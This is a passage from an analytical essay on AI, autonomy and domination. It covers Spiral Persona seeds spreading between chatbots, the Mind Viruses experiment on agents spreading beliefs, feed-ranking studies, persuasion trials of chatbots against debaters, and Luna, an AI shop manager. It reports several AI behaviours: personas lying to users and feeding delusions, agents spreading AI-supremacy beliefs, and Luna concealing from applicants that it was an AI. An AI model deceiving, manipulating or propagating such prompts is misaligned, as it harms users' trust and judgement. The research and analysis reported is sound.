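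Lopez's original cases already fit the second of those conditions fairly well, since the same pair would often post seeds, keep spores and run a forum. Nobody seems to have published a count of strains since. When Lopez went back to the recorded cases in December 2025, only about half were still active. New strains have less chance to develop in a shrinking population, so there may have been too few cases for Douglas's approach to work. He had allowed for this, and said his approach would then not be very useful for prediction.

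It is also unclear how much the seeds copy. Douglas mentions prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion doesn't have to carry much information, because the other protein could already take that shape. If nearly any mystical prompt would bring out a Spiral Persona in GPT-4o, the wording of a particular seed matters little, and selection has little to act on.

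### Later experiments

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread among AI agents with no people involved. In one experiment, they gave six agents a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the view that AIs should dominate humans. They used another model to rewrite the instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the belief best. They counted an agent as infected if it ended up advocating the belief in its memory file.

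The whale belief spread even among agents that refused to adopt AI supremacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, for example, stopped to plan a system for listening to whales. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well, and a short warning in the agents' instructions protected the agents almost completely. Consciousness, persistence, "resonance" and science-fiction role-play also recurred in the successful prompts, whatever belief they were spreading.

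This supports Douglas's claim that text can spread from model to model by persuading each one to pass it on. It is also slight evidence against his prediction that the mystical style is easy to replace, since a similar style kept coming back. But one model did all the rewriting, so some of the style may have come from that model. The researchers also started each outbreak themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such patterns arise on their own.

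Other researchers have studied what happens to the people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses actual conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 test conversations of twenty turns each and compares the chat services people use with the direct connections that researchers normally test. Both papers concern delusions rather than copying, and someone can be badly deluded by a chatbot without ever posting a seed.

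### Misplaced altruism

The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on Lopez's post, thought the comparison with parasites was misleading. These personas say they are conscious, suffering and in need of help. A user who believes them has an obvious reason to post their manifestos, just as she might pass on a letter from a prisoner. If she is wrong about the facts, she is a misguided altruist, whereas hosts don't normally choose to help their parasites.

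He imagined someone describing Christianity as an odd kind of text that infects people and makes them build large buildings to read it aloud in. This description leaves out that Christians spread the text because they believe it is true. Another commenter replied that studying how religions spread can be illuminating even without going into their doctrines, and that the personas most likely to spread will claim to be conscious whether or not they are. nostalgebraist answered that this explanation already depends on psychology, because claims of suffering help a text spread only if people care about suffering and believe the claims.

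Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but denied that this affected whether the personas were parasites. An ant infected with a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought the personas had encouraged users to feel important, as early members of a new era, and that this feeling motivated them in addition to kindness. Other commenters suspected that the users had already been inclined to think that way.

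The happy ant shows that a host can feel good while something lives at its expense. The example doesn't counter nostalgebraist's point about reasons, because a chemical causes the ant's happiness, not anything the ant has learned. Lopez and nostalgebraist could both be right, since a text may spread at its readers' expense while each reader may still pass it on for a reason she understands and accepts.

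### Persuaded or bypassed?

Unlike the ant, someone influenced through her beliefs can discover that they are false and stop. Lopez reports that users most often broke away after catching the AI in too blatant a lie. Even if a cockroach could learn what the wasp was going to do, it still wouldn't walk away, because the venom's effect doesn't depend on the cockroach's beliefs.

Influence through beliefs can still do harm. A con artist's victim hands over her savings for reasons she accepts, and Pettit counts misleading someone about her options as interference. Influence can also affect a person's ability to weigh reasons. One man who commented on Lopez's post described months with a persona during which he hardly ate or slept, felt invincible and barely noticed that he had broken his arm. Another reader thought he was describing mania. We can't tell from his account whether the chatbot brought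 this on or he was becoming manic anyway. Whatever the cause, someone in that state is less able to notice a lie.

Suppose a user is thinking clearly but has been wrongly convinced that her chatbot suffers, and she spends her evenings posting its appeals. By the definition used here she keeps her autonomy, because she is acting on her own value of helping those who suffer. Her efforts are wasted, like those of a man who sends money to a village after a false report of a flood. If nobody meant to deceive her, it is also hard to say who has interfered with her. A person can lose many evenings to an honest mistake without being unfree.

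The user who copies out base64 is a harder case. He has agreed to pass on messages, as a courier agrees to carry a sealed letter, but he can't read them, so he can't judge whether he wants to pass on a particular one. His values explain why he carries messages, but they have nothing to do with what the messages contain. If his chatbot's persona used one to ask the other persona to get money out of its user, he would be helping with something he had never considered.

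Whether anything controls these users depends on whether we mean the text pattern or the chatbot by "the parasite". The text pattern doesn't monitor anyone, and if a user loses interest, it gets copied less but doesn't respond. The chatbot does receive each reply and can adapt its next message, so it has the feedback and the means of correction that nobody has shown in the fungus. It is doubtful, though, that its target is to get the text copied. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people like, so GPT-4o may have been steering users towards enjoying the conversation, with the manifestos as a side effect. In that case, the chatbot wasn't steering users in order to get the text copied, whereas the wasp leads the cockroach away in order to feed her larva.

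OpenAI's power over these users is much easier to establish. It could take away a companion they had come to love, as it did with GPT-4o in August 2025. It restored the model when enough of them complained, but nothing obliged it to.

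## Recommendation feeds and persuasive chatbots: taking data and steering behaviour

A company that trains a chatbot on people's approval may end up steering its users towards whatever they approve of. Social media companies have long done something similar with recommendation feeds, the endless lists of posts and videos that a program picks for each user. The program records what people do and uses that record to decide what they see next, so taking data and steering behaviour are stages of one process.

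### How a feed works

Suppose Maya opens a video app, watches all of a clip about restoring canal boats, skips a recipe, and spends a minute reading an argument about cyclists. The company logs all of this, including how long she pauses over each post.

A program then predicts how she would respond to hundreds of other posts. It has learned from the logs of millions of people, so it can guess that someone who finishes canal-boat videos may like one about steam engines. Next, it ranks the posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that platforms largely choose the items they predict will produce views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. A simple ranking rule multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results. In the invented numbers below, a like is always worth one point.

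| Post | Chance she likes it | Chance she replies | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engine video | 20% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Row about cyclists | 5% | 6% | 0.65 | 0.17 |

Somebody at the company chose the weights that rank Maya's feed. If a reply is worth ten points, she sees the quarrel first, and if it is worth two, she sees the steam engine first, though her tastes are the same in both cases.

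The program then records what she does. It shows her more quarrels if she replies to this one and fewer if she scrolls past. Engineers also adjust the weights for everybody, often after testing a new version on a sample of users to see whether they stay longer.

Logging what people like Maya do and predicting what they will buy only uses them. The company could sell those forecasts to a shop and profit from Maya's data without steering her, much as companies profit from Henrietta Lacks's cells. Ranking posts influences her because it changes what she sees. Control could begin once the program measures her response and uses it to pick the next post, since it then has feedback and a means of correction.

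Control also needs a target, which here is usually how long Maya stays or how much she responds. So the feed may partly control how much time she spends on it without controlling her opinions. If seeing a hundred arguments about cyclists makes her dislike cyclists, the feed has changed her mind, but nothing was monitoring her view of cyclists or would have corrected it if she had started to like them.

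A company can use one person's data to steer someone else. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, point out that a model can learn from as little as a fifth of a population and then make predictions about the rest. If Maya shares everything and her neighbour Tom shares as little as he can, the company can still use Maya's logs to work out what will keep Tom watching.

### From predicting people to steering them

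In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology firms began by extracting data about people's behaviour and then moved on to shaping it. In her account, Google discovered in the early 2000s that the logs it kept to improve its search engine could also predict which advertisements people would click. She calls the data a firm doesn't need to improve its service "behavioural surplus". She argues that firms then competed to make better predictions, and found that the most reliable way to predict people's behaviour was to steer it.

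One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walk around real towns catching imaginary creatures. Shops and restaurants paid to have attractions placed at their doors, and the price depended on how many players turned up, so the game's maker was selling visits rather than forecasts. The media scholar Joseph Jones gives a popular version of the same idea in Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, writing that while we use our phones, cars and home assistants, "they are also using us".

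Zuboff calls the result "remote control". The main criticism is that the steering works much less well than the firms tell their advertisers. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, attacks what he calls the control argument, which holds that apps control people by capturing their attention automatically. He reports that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots. In one 2009 study, 8 per cent of users made 85 per cent of the clicks. Another study, of more than a million customers, found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between twenty and forty.

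White also doubts that attention works as the control argument assumes. What catches someone's attention depends on her past experience, her mood and what she cares about, as well as on how bright or loud it is. He thinks feeds harm people in another way, and draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that simple scores can displace richer values. For example, someone who joined a site to keep up with friends may come to care mainly about how many likes she gets. That would threaten her autonomy even if she never bought anything because of an advertisement.

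Evidence about advertisements can't refute everything Zuboff says. Firms may be trying to shape behaviour even if they fail, and a feed whose advertisements sell nothing may still keep people scrolling for an hour. But if she is right that firms have acquired the means to steer people, changing a feed should change what its users think or do. Several groups of researchers have now tried changing feeds to test this.

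### Experiments on feeds

In the most notorious experiment, Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 without telling them, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. The paper, published in 2014, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positive posts themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand. An effect that small could hardly have mattered to anyone, but the study caused an outcry because Facebook had tried to change people's moods without asking.

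During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content those users saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Later researchers found ways to experiment without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. *Science* published the paper under another title in 2025. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

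People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and felt less angry and sad while scrolling. People who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees and felt angrier and sadder. These emotional effects had worn off by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed that X itself had designed. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared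 with 20 per cent of those who didn't. On an index of all the political questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of a hundred people past about five others. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't change.

Switching the other way had no effect on political attitudes. According to the researchers, this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they leave it. This may also help explain why the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect, since its participants had already used ranked feeds for years. The feed's influence therefore looks more like Dennett's bullet than his drone, because it continues after the program stops choosing the posts.

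*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning users, so it wasn't simply giving people what they already agreed with. This doesn't show that anyone at X set out to make users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. The audit also found that the ranked feed showed 39 per cent more toxic content than the chronological one. A program that rewards replies could promote angry posts without anyone caring about their politics.

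In the largest of the experiments run without a platform's help, Stray and colleagues tried to improve people's feeds. They randomly gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative added news from reliable sources, and another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. People with the alternative feeds spent about twenty seconds less a day on Facebook and twenty seconds more on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

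These experiments support part of Zuboff's claim, because ranking changes some attitudes. The changes are small, though, and the extensions worked only on computers, so many participants presumably still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones. A company that controlled everything someone saw for ten years might have much more influence than researchers had in ten days, or people might get used to the feed and stop responding.

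### Chatbots against champion debaters

A chatbot ought to be better than a feed at changing someone's mind, because it can make its own case and answer each objection, while a feed can only choose among existing content. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first version June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

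In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about fourteen minutes with a partner who was trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

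The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
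| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, practising against the AI. They could see how far each of their old conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

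When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, from 37 at its normal speed and length to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at noticing inaccuracy, since those who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

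In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who had taken part in the political conversations and replied, most of them ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When people got another £1 and another chance to donate, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

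There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people outside an experiment would spend fourteen minutes typing messages to someone trying to change their view of a policy. Friends or doorstep canvassers might have been more persuasive.

During the conversation, the chatbot meets all three conditions for control. Its instructions give it a target, the person's replies provide feedback, and it can change its approach in the next message. But it doesn't succeed reliably enough to be in control. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. A driver wouldn't be in control of a car that responded to the steering wheel less than half the time, and the same reasoning applies to the chatbot.

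The chatbot also works by making claims, so whether it threatens someone's autonomy depends largely on what it claims. Someone who changes her mind because she learned something true and relevant still governs herself by her own reasons, even if a campaign chose which truths to tell her. If the claims are false, the chatbot has misled her, and she may act on a reason she would reject if she checked it.

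The results weaken the connection Zuboff draws between extracting data about people and steering them. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information, and the quantity of information seems to explain much of the models' lead. Persuading this way doesn't appear to require a detailed record of the listener's life, though it does require the enormous amount of text that AI companies used to train the models, most of which other people wrote.

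### Steering a result without steering a person

Piccardi and colleagues report that people warmed to the other party by about two degrees on average. Everyone may have warmed by two degrees, or one person in ten may have warmed by twenty and the rest not at all. Either way, the result doesn't mean that the researchers could have chosen a particular participant and made her like her opponents.

Small effects on individuals can still decide something large, such as an election. Suppose Adams gets 5,020,000 votes and Brown gets 4,980,000. If 20,001 Adams supporters, about one in 250, switch to Brown, Brown wins. A campaign could therefore change the result with messages that had only a tiny chance of working on any particular person.

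Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation" and think it is more troubling than anything feeds do to most individuals. A platform's owner who could watch the polls and adjust the ranking until his candidate was ahead would control the election without controlling any voter, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without controlling any single molecule. None of these experiments comes close to showing that anyone can do this. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, not votes, and found no change in party loyalty.

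Rival campaigns might also cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this wouldn't limit the companies that supply the AI, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

Benn and Lazar also argue that stochastic manipulation wrongs each individual less than manipulation that is sure to succeed, because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect. I doubt this. A fraudster who emails a million pensioners, expecting to fool a thousand, doesn't seem to respect them any more than one who visits a single pensioner he knows he can fool. But they are right that each pensioner has less to fear from the email than from the visit.

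### Power that the companies haven't used

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the republican idea of freedom to AI. It argues that companies dominate their users even if they never interfere with them, because executives can change what billions of people see whenever they like, and those people cannot hold them to account. Hamilton accepts that recent research has allayed some fears about feeds radicalising people, but he thinks users can be dominated regardless. Measuring how feeds affect people may therefore be the wrong way to test whether users are free.

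Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser, so that advertisements for rings won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison seems strained, since people also hide presents from their children without being dominated by them. A better example would be a baker who finds all her customers through Instagram and never criticises Meta there because it could ruin her if it chose.

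Hamilton also says that companies have the power to interfere at will with users' political beliefs. The experiments are harder to set aside here, because on Pettit's definition a company dominates someone in a choice only if it can interfere in that choice, and the experiments are evidence of whether it can. If the most a company can do is make people two degrees cooler towards their opponents, it can't alter their beliefs at will. Persuasion by honest argument also may not count as interference.

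Companies' power over what people see, and over who sees them, is much less doubtful. X can demote a user's posts or close her account at any time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' ranked feeds with what they would have seen in chronological order, and found that Twitter's ranking gave Musk, its owner, disproportionate exposure. The study doesn't establish that he ordered this, but users who disliked it had no way to make him change it. So Hamilton's argument is more convincing about speech and attention than about belief.

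Hamilton argues that users cannot easily leave, because avoiding every service that gathers data would mean giving up most of the internet, including email that people need for work. Google is hard to give up for this reason, but most people could delete X and lose very little. On Lovett's account, domination depends partly on how much the weaker party would lose by leaving, so X dominates someone who reads it on the bus much less than Instagram dominates the baker.

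Hamilton adds that people who leave will still live under politicians whom the remaining users elect. This is also true of people who never read newspapers, and he agrees that newspapers and television may raise the same problem. Even so, leaving protects someone only from what the feed does to her directly.

Benn and Lazar give a better reason to think that leaving doesn't help much. If enough of Tom's neighbours share their data, a company can predict nearly as much about him from the few details he can't avoid giving it. He can escape its predictions only by not using the service at all, which isn't a reasonable alternative if he needs it. His agreement to the company's terms therefore does little to justify them.

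They don't conclude that the company exploits Tom as an individual. They define exploitation as deliberately using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to accept terms they would never accept if the two sides were more equal. Tom's data is worth almost nothing by itself, and in return he gets free maps and email. They compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a valuable jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and does the hard work of assembling it doesn't obviously exploit any one seller. But if the sellers had bargained together, they could have demanded far more, including a say in what the collector does with the puzzle. By agreeing to terms individually, users have accidentally given technology firms control over what happens to their combined data.

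As a remedy, Hamilton wants international institutions that can hold companies to account. Benn and Lazar agree that the companies' power needs a legitimate authority over it, but they fear that a government with the same access to people's digital lives would be worse than the companies.

Giving individual users more choice is less risky, and European Union law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, someone who switches to a chronological feed may keep seeing posts from accounts that the ranked feed led her to follow.

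## AI systems that hire and manage people

Leaving a job usually means losing income, which is rarely true of giving up a social media feed. In 2026 a few people began working for AI agents, programs built on language models that can take a long series of actions, such as sending emails and spending money, in pursuit of a goal. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent hires the staff and sets their hours. On a website called RentAHuman, agents can pay strangers to run single errands. Employers have always used and directed their workers, so neither relation is new. It is less clear whether the program, the company behind it, or the two together have power over these workers.

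### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Andon Market opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and prints. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits (SFist, 2026).

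Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about twenty interviews, lasting five to fifteen minutes each, with its camera off. It hired two people at first and had hired a third by the summer. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that saying so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates" and put good ones off. One of the first two employees, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would talk to a human during the interviews, and Luna told him he wouldn't. On Pettit's view, an applicant who turned down another job before learning that her new boss was an AI could fairly complain of interference.

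The staff's legal employer is Andon Labs, not Luna, and the company guarantees their pay. It promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" but, as Fortune (2026) points out, added "For now." Republican theorists would worry about that qualification. The staff have a legal right to wages they have earned, but they have human oversight of Luna only because the company has chosen to provide it.

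Luna meets the three conditions for control. Its target is a profitable shop that is staffed during opening hours. It learns what is happening from cameras and messages, and it can respond with new instructions or a new rota. But it controls people badly. When one employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna gave permission and then withdrew it. The employee went anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

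The staff still can't do much without Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had given staff permission to. Nobody was directing the employee at that moment, but the employee still wasn't free to make a simple sale. Pettit describes options as doors that a doorkeeper can close, and here the door stayed locked while the doorkeeper was away.

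Andon Labs hasn't made money from anyone's work in the shop. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. But the company benefits from employees even when they sell nothing, because its business is finding out how agents behave, and the staff's behaviour is part of what it studies. It published a long account of one employee's lateness and snack runs, which newspapers in several countries repeated.

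### The first dismissal

Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but never took formal action, and at some point it lost the handbook from its memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that staff at Andon Labs then told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was really the right fit.

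Even then, Luna's first recommendation was a formal warning. It changed this to dismissal after a human manager told it that the employee had already had warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It also advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human for the first time. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* reports that some advocates reacted with alarm about "robo-bosses". The events support a weaker description, because people raised the question of dismissal, supplied the fact that changed the answer, and dismissed the employee themselves. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) concludes that humans shaped the decision as well as carrying it out.

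Luna's part may still have been more than a formality. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said that he and his colleagues would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that they thought this one was warranted. They seem to have asked whether the dismissal was acceptable, not whether they would have chosen it. Whether Luna decided anything depends on what would have happened if it had stuck to a warning. If the lab would have let the employee stay, then the employee was dismissed because of Luna's recommendation, but if the lab would have kept prompting until it got a dismissal, the lab decided. The lab has published nothing that settles this.

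Andon Labs later replayed the case on seven leading AI models. The most capable ones also chose dismissal, and weaker ones hesitated more. The models were asked whether to fire a person who is nearly always late, so the replay doesn't show that they would raise the matter themselves. Luna's record suggests they might not. In July an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

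Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the first employee much sooner. He also worries that companies are training newer models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals. The staff at Andon Market are therefore a little like the kind master's slave, though far better protected. Their manager, Luna, is lenient, but they have no say in whether it stays so. In about four months, Luna ran on three different Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, and Claude Fable 5 by July.

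### Errands for strangers

RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets an AI agent search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, book one, and pay through an account that holds the money until the task is done. People can also post tasks through a web page, so a worker can't assume her client is an AI.

The site soon claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, but it had little work for that many people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted every task open to the public on 20 February and found 303 listings, while the homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks. The homepage figure was the number of places for workers, and each listing had about forty on average. Even if only 200,000 people had signed up, there was one place for every seventeen of them.

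Open places don't always lead to payment. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services on the site that month and earned nothing. One agent accepted him to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office as publicity for a startup, then sent him ten messages in less than a day when he delayed. These are early figures from one site, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against generalising before researchers have repeated the count elsewhere and over time.

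A client can use someone for a single errand while having very little control over them. If a client pays someone twenty dollars to photograph a shop window, the client benefits, but the worker decides when to go, how to get there and what to do afterwards. The agent trying to get the flowers delivered could detect that nothing was happening, but it could only ask again. Rogers ignored it and lost only the fee.

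A client's control over a worker depends partly on the proof it demands. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines the proof required in RentAHuman's listings. A photograph of the finished job lets a client check the result once. A live video of the whole errand would let it check every step and send corrections, which would make the job much like a shift under Andon Market's cameras. The client has good reason to want proof because it can't inspect the work in person. A platform therefore has to make evidence trustworthy without putting workers under surveillance.

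Errands also raise a problem about consent. One person might photograph the entrance to an office for a client, another might ask the receptionist when the building closes, and a third might collect a parcel there. Each task looks harmless, and each worker agrees to hers, but none of them knows what the combined tasks are for. Like the chatbot user who copied out messages he couldn't read, they can't judge what they are helping with. The early count of listings found clients using the site for abusive purposes.

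With so many workers and so few tasks, clients can offer low pay and ask for a lot of proof. This reverses the pit case in which a hundred rescuers compete to throw a rope. But hardly anyone can be living on what the site pays, so most of its workers must have other income and can afford to turn down a bad offer. On Lovett's view, they therefore depend on the site very little. If someone relied on such a site for most of their income, its power to close their account would matter far more than anything a single client could do.

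| | Andon Market | RentAHuman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who benefits?** | Andon Labs, through research and publicity; the staff, through wages | The client, if someone does the task; the worker, if the client chooses and pays her |
| **Who directs the work?** | Luna sets hours and tasks and watches by camera; Andon Labs can overrule it | The client describes the result; the worker mostly decides how to get there |
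| **Who can end the relation?** | The employee can resign; Andon Labs can dismiss, on Luna's advice | Either side, and it usually ends with the task anyway |
| **What else could the worker do?** | Look for another shop job, probably with some loss of pay in between | Rely on whatever she already lives on |

### Can a program dominate anyone?

A monitored employee may be dominated if her manager can have her dismissed. Vrousalis would add that Andon Labs controls her labour through Luna. But Lovett and Pettit hold that only an agent can dominate her, and it isn't obvious that Luna is one.

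The simplest answer is that the power belongs to the owner. Andon Labs legally owns the whole shop, although the shop's website calls Luna the "Owner" and Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its position to a chief executive's. A separate program alerts the lab when Luna breaks its instructions, and people at the lab can then step in. On this view, Luna is only Andon Labs' means of control, like the thermostat in Chin and colleagues' office.

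This answer has the advantage of identifying someone who can be sued. But a person can dominate others while acting for someone else. Plantation owners often lived elsewhere and left an overseer in charge. The owner could dismiss the overseer at any time, but the slaves were still at the overseer's mercy all day. So Andon Labs' ability to overrule Luna doesn't show that Luna has no power of its own. To conclude that, we also need a reason to think that Luna, unlike an overseer, isn't an agent.

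Luna is an agent by one well-known standard. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. They count it as a simple agent because it has a goal, forms a picture of its surroundings, and acts to make them match the goal. Luna does all this with a much wider range of goals and actions. Pettit also requires a dominator to know about its power. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, answers "technically yes" to the question of whether Luna can fire employees. Some philosophers will deny that producing this answer amounts to knowing anything. They need to explain what is missing, since Luna's emails and rotas presuppose its authority over the staff.

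The changes of model are a problem for this second answer. If each model is a separate agent, then the agent with power over the staff in April had none by July, even though the staff's position had hardly changed. "Luna" seems more like the name of a job than of the model doing it. Companies replace human managers too, and we can say that each manager dominated the staff in turn while the company dominated them throughout. If we say the same of the models, they have some power, but the company is the more important dominator.

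On Kolodny's view, taking orders from Luna wouldn't make anyone its inferior, because Luna isn't a person. An employee might still find this demeaning, and could complain that the people at Andon Labs had put her in that position.

Third, the power may belong to a group agent that includes the people and the program. A company makes decisions through the roles its members fill, and some of its decisions don't belong to any one member. The dismissal fits this description well. A person asked the question, Luna recommended a warning, a person mentioned the earlier warnings, Luna changed its recommendation, and several people approved it. Perhaps Andon Labs dismissed the employee, which would explain why nobody can say which of them did.

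Luna seems to take part in the group's decisions, whether or not it would be an agent outside the group. According to the post in Luna's name, no human approved in advance its orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to employees' schedules. The company acts through Luna in these matters just as it would through a human manager. Someone could object that Luna is only a tool, like a spreadsheet that ranks staff by sales, but a spreadsheet leaves the decision to whoever reads it.

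For Andon Market the group answer is the most convincing, but choosing the owner answer instead would make little practical difference, because either way the staff are subject to the power of Andon Labs, which signs their contracts. Courts have also been willing to consider claims against the company behind the software. *From Hire to Fire* describes the case of a man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by the software firm Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, and the court allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of other applicants as well.

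The two views disagree when no person or company directs the program. Suppose the owner of an agent on RentAHuman dies and the agent keeps hiring people with the money left in an account. It can still refuse to release a payment or book someone else next time. On the owner view, these workers have no dominator. We can say that anyone has power over them only if we accept that a program can itself be a dominator. The agent's power is slight if each worker does a single errand, but it would be considerable if the agent had employed someone full time for years.

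Whichever answer is right, the staff of Andon Market are vulnerable to dismissal because of Californian employment law, not because their manager is software. Most employers in the state can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an unlawful one such as race. A human manager at the shop would have had much the same power and might have used it sooner.

### Rules for challenging a decision

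Lawmakers have begun to put automated management under the kind of rules that republicans want for any powerful party.

In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a "No Robo Bosses" Act, which would have required human oversight of decisions to promote, demote, discipline or fire workers (Fortune, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In September 2026 California passed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, too late to apply to the dismissal at Andon Market.

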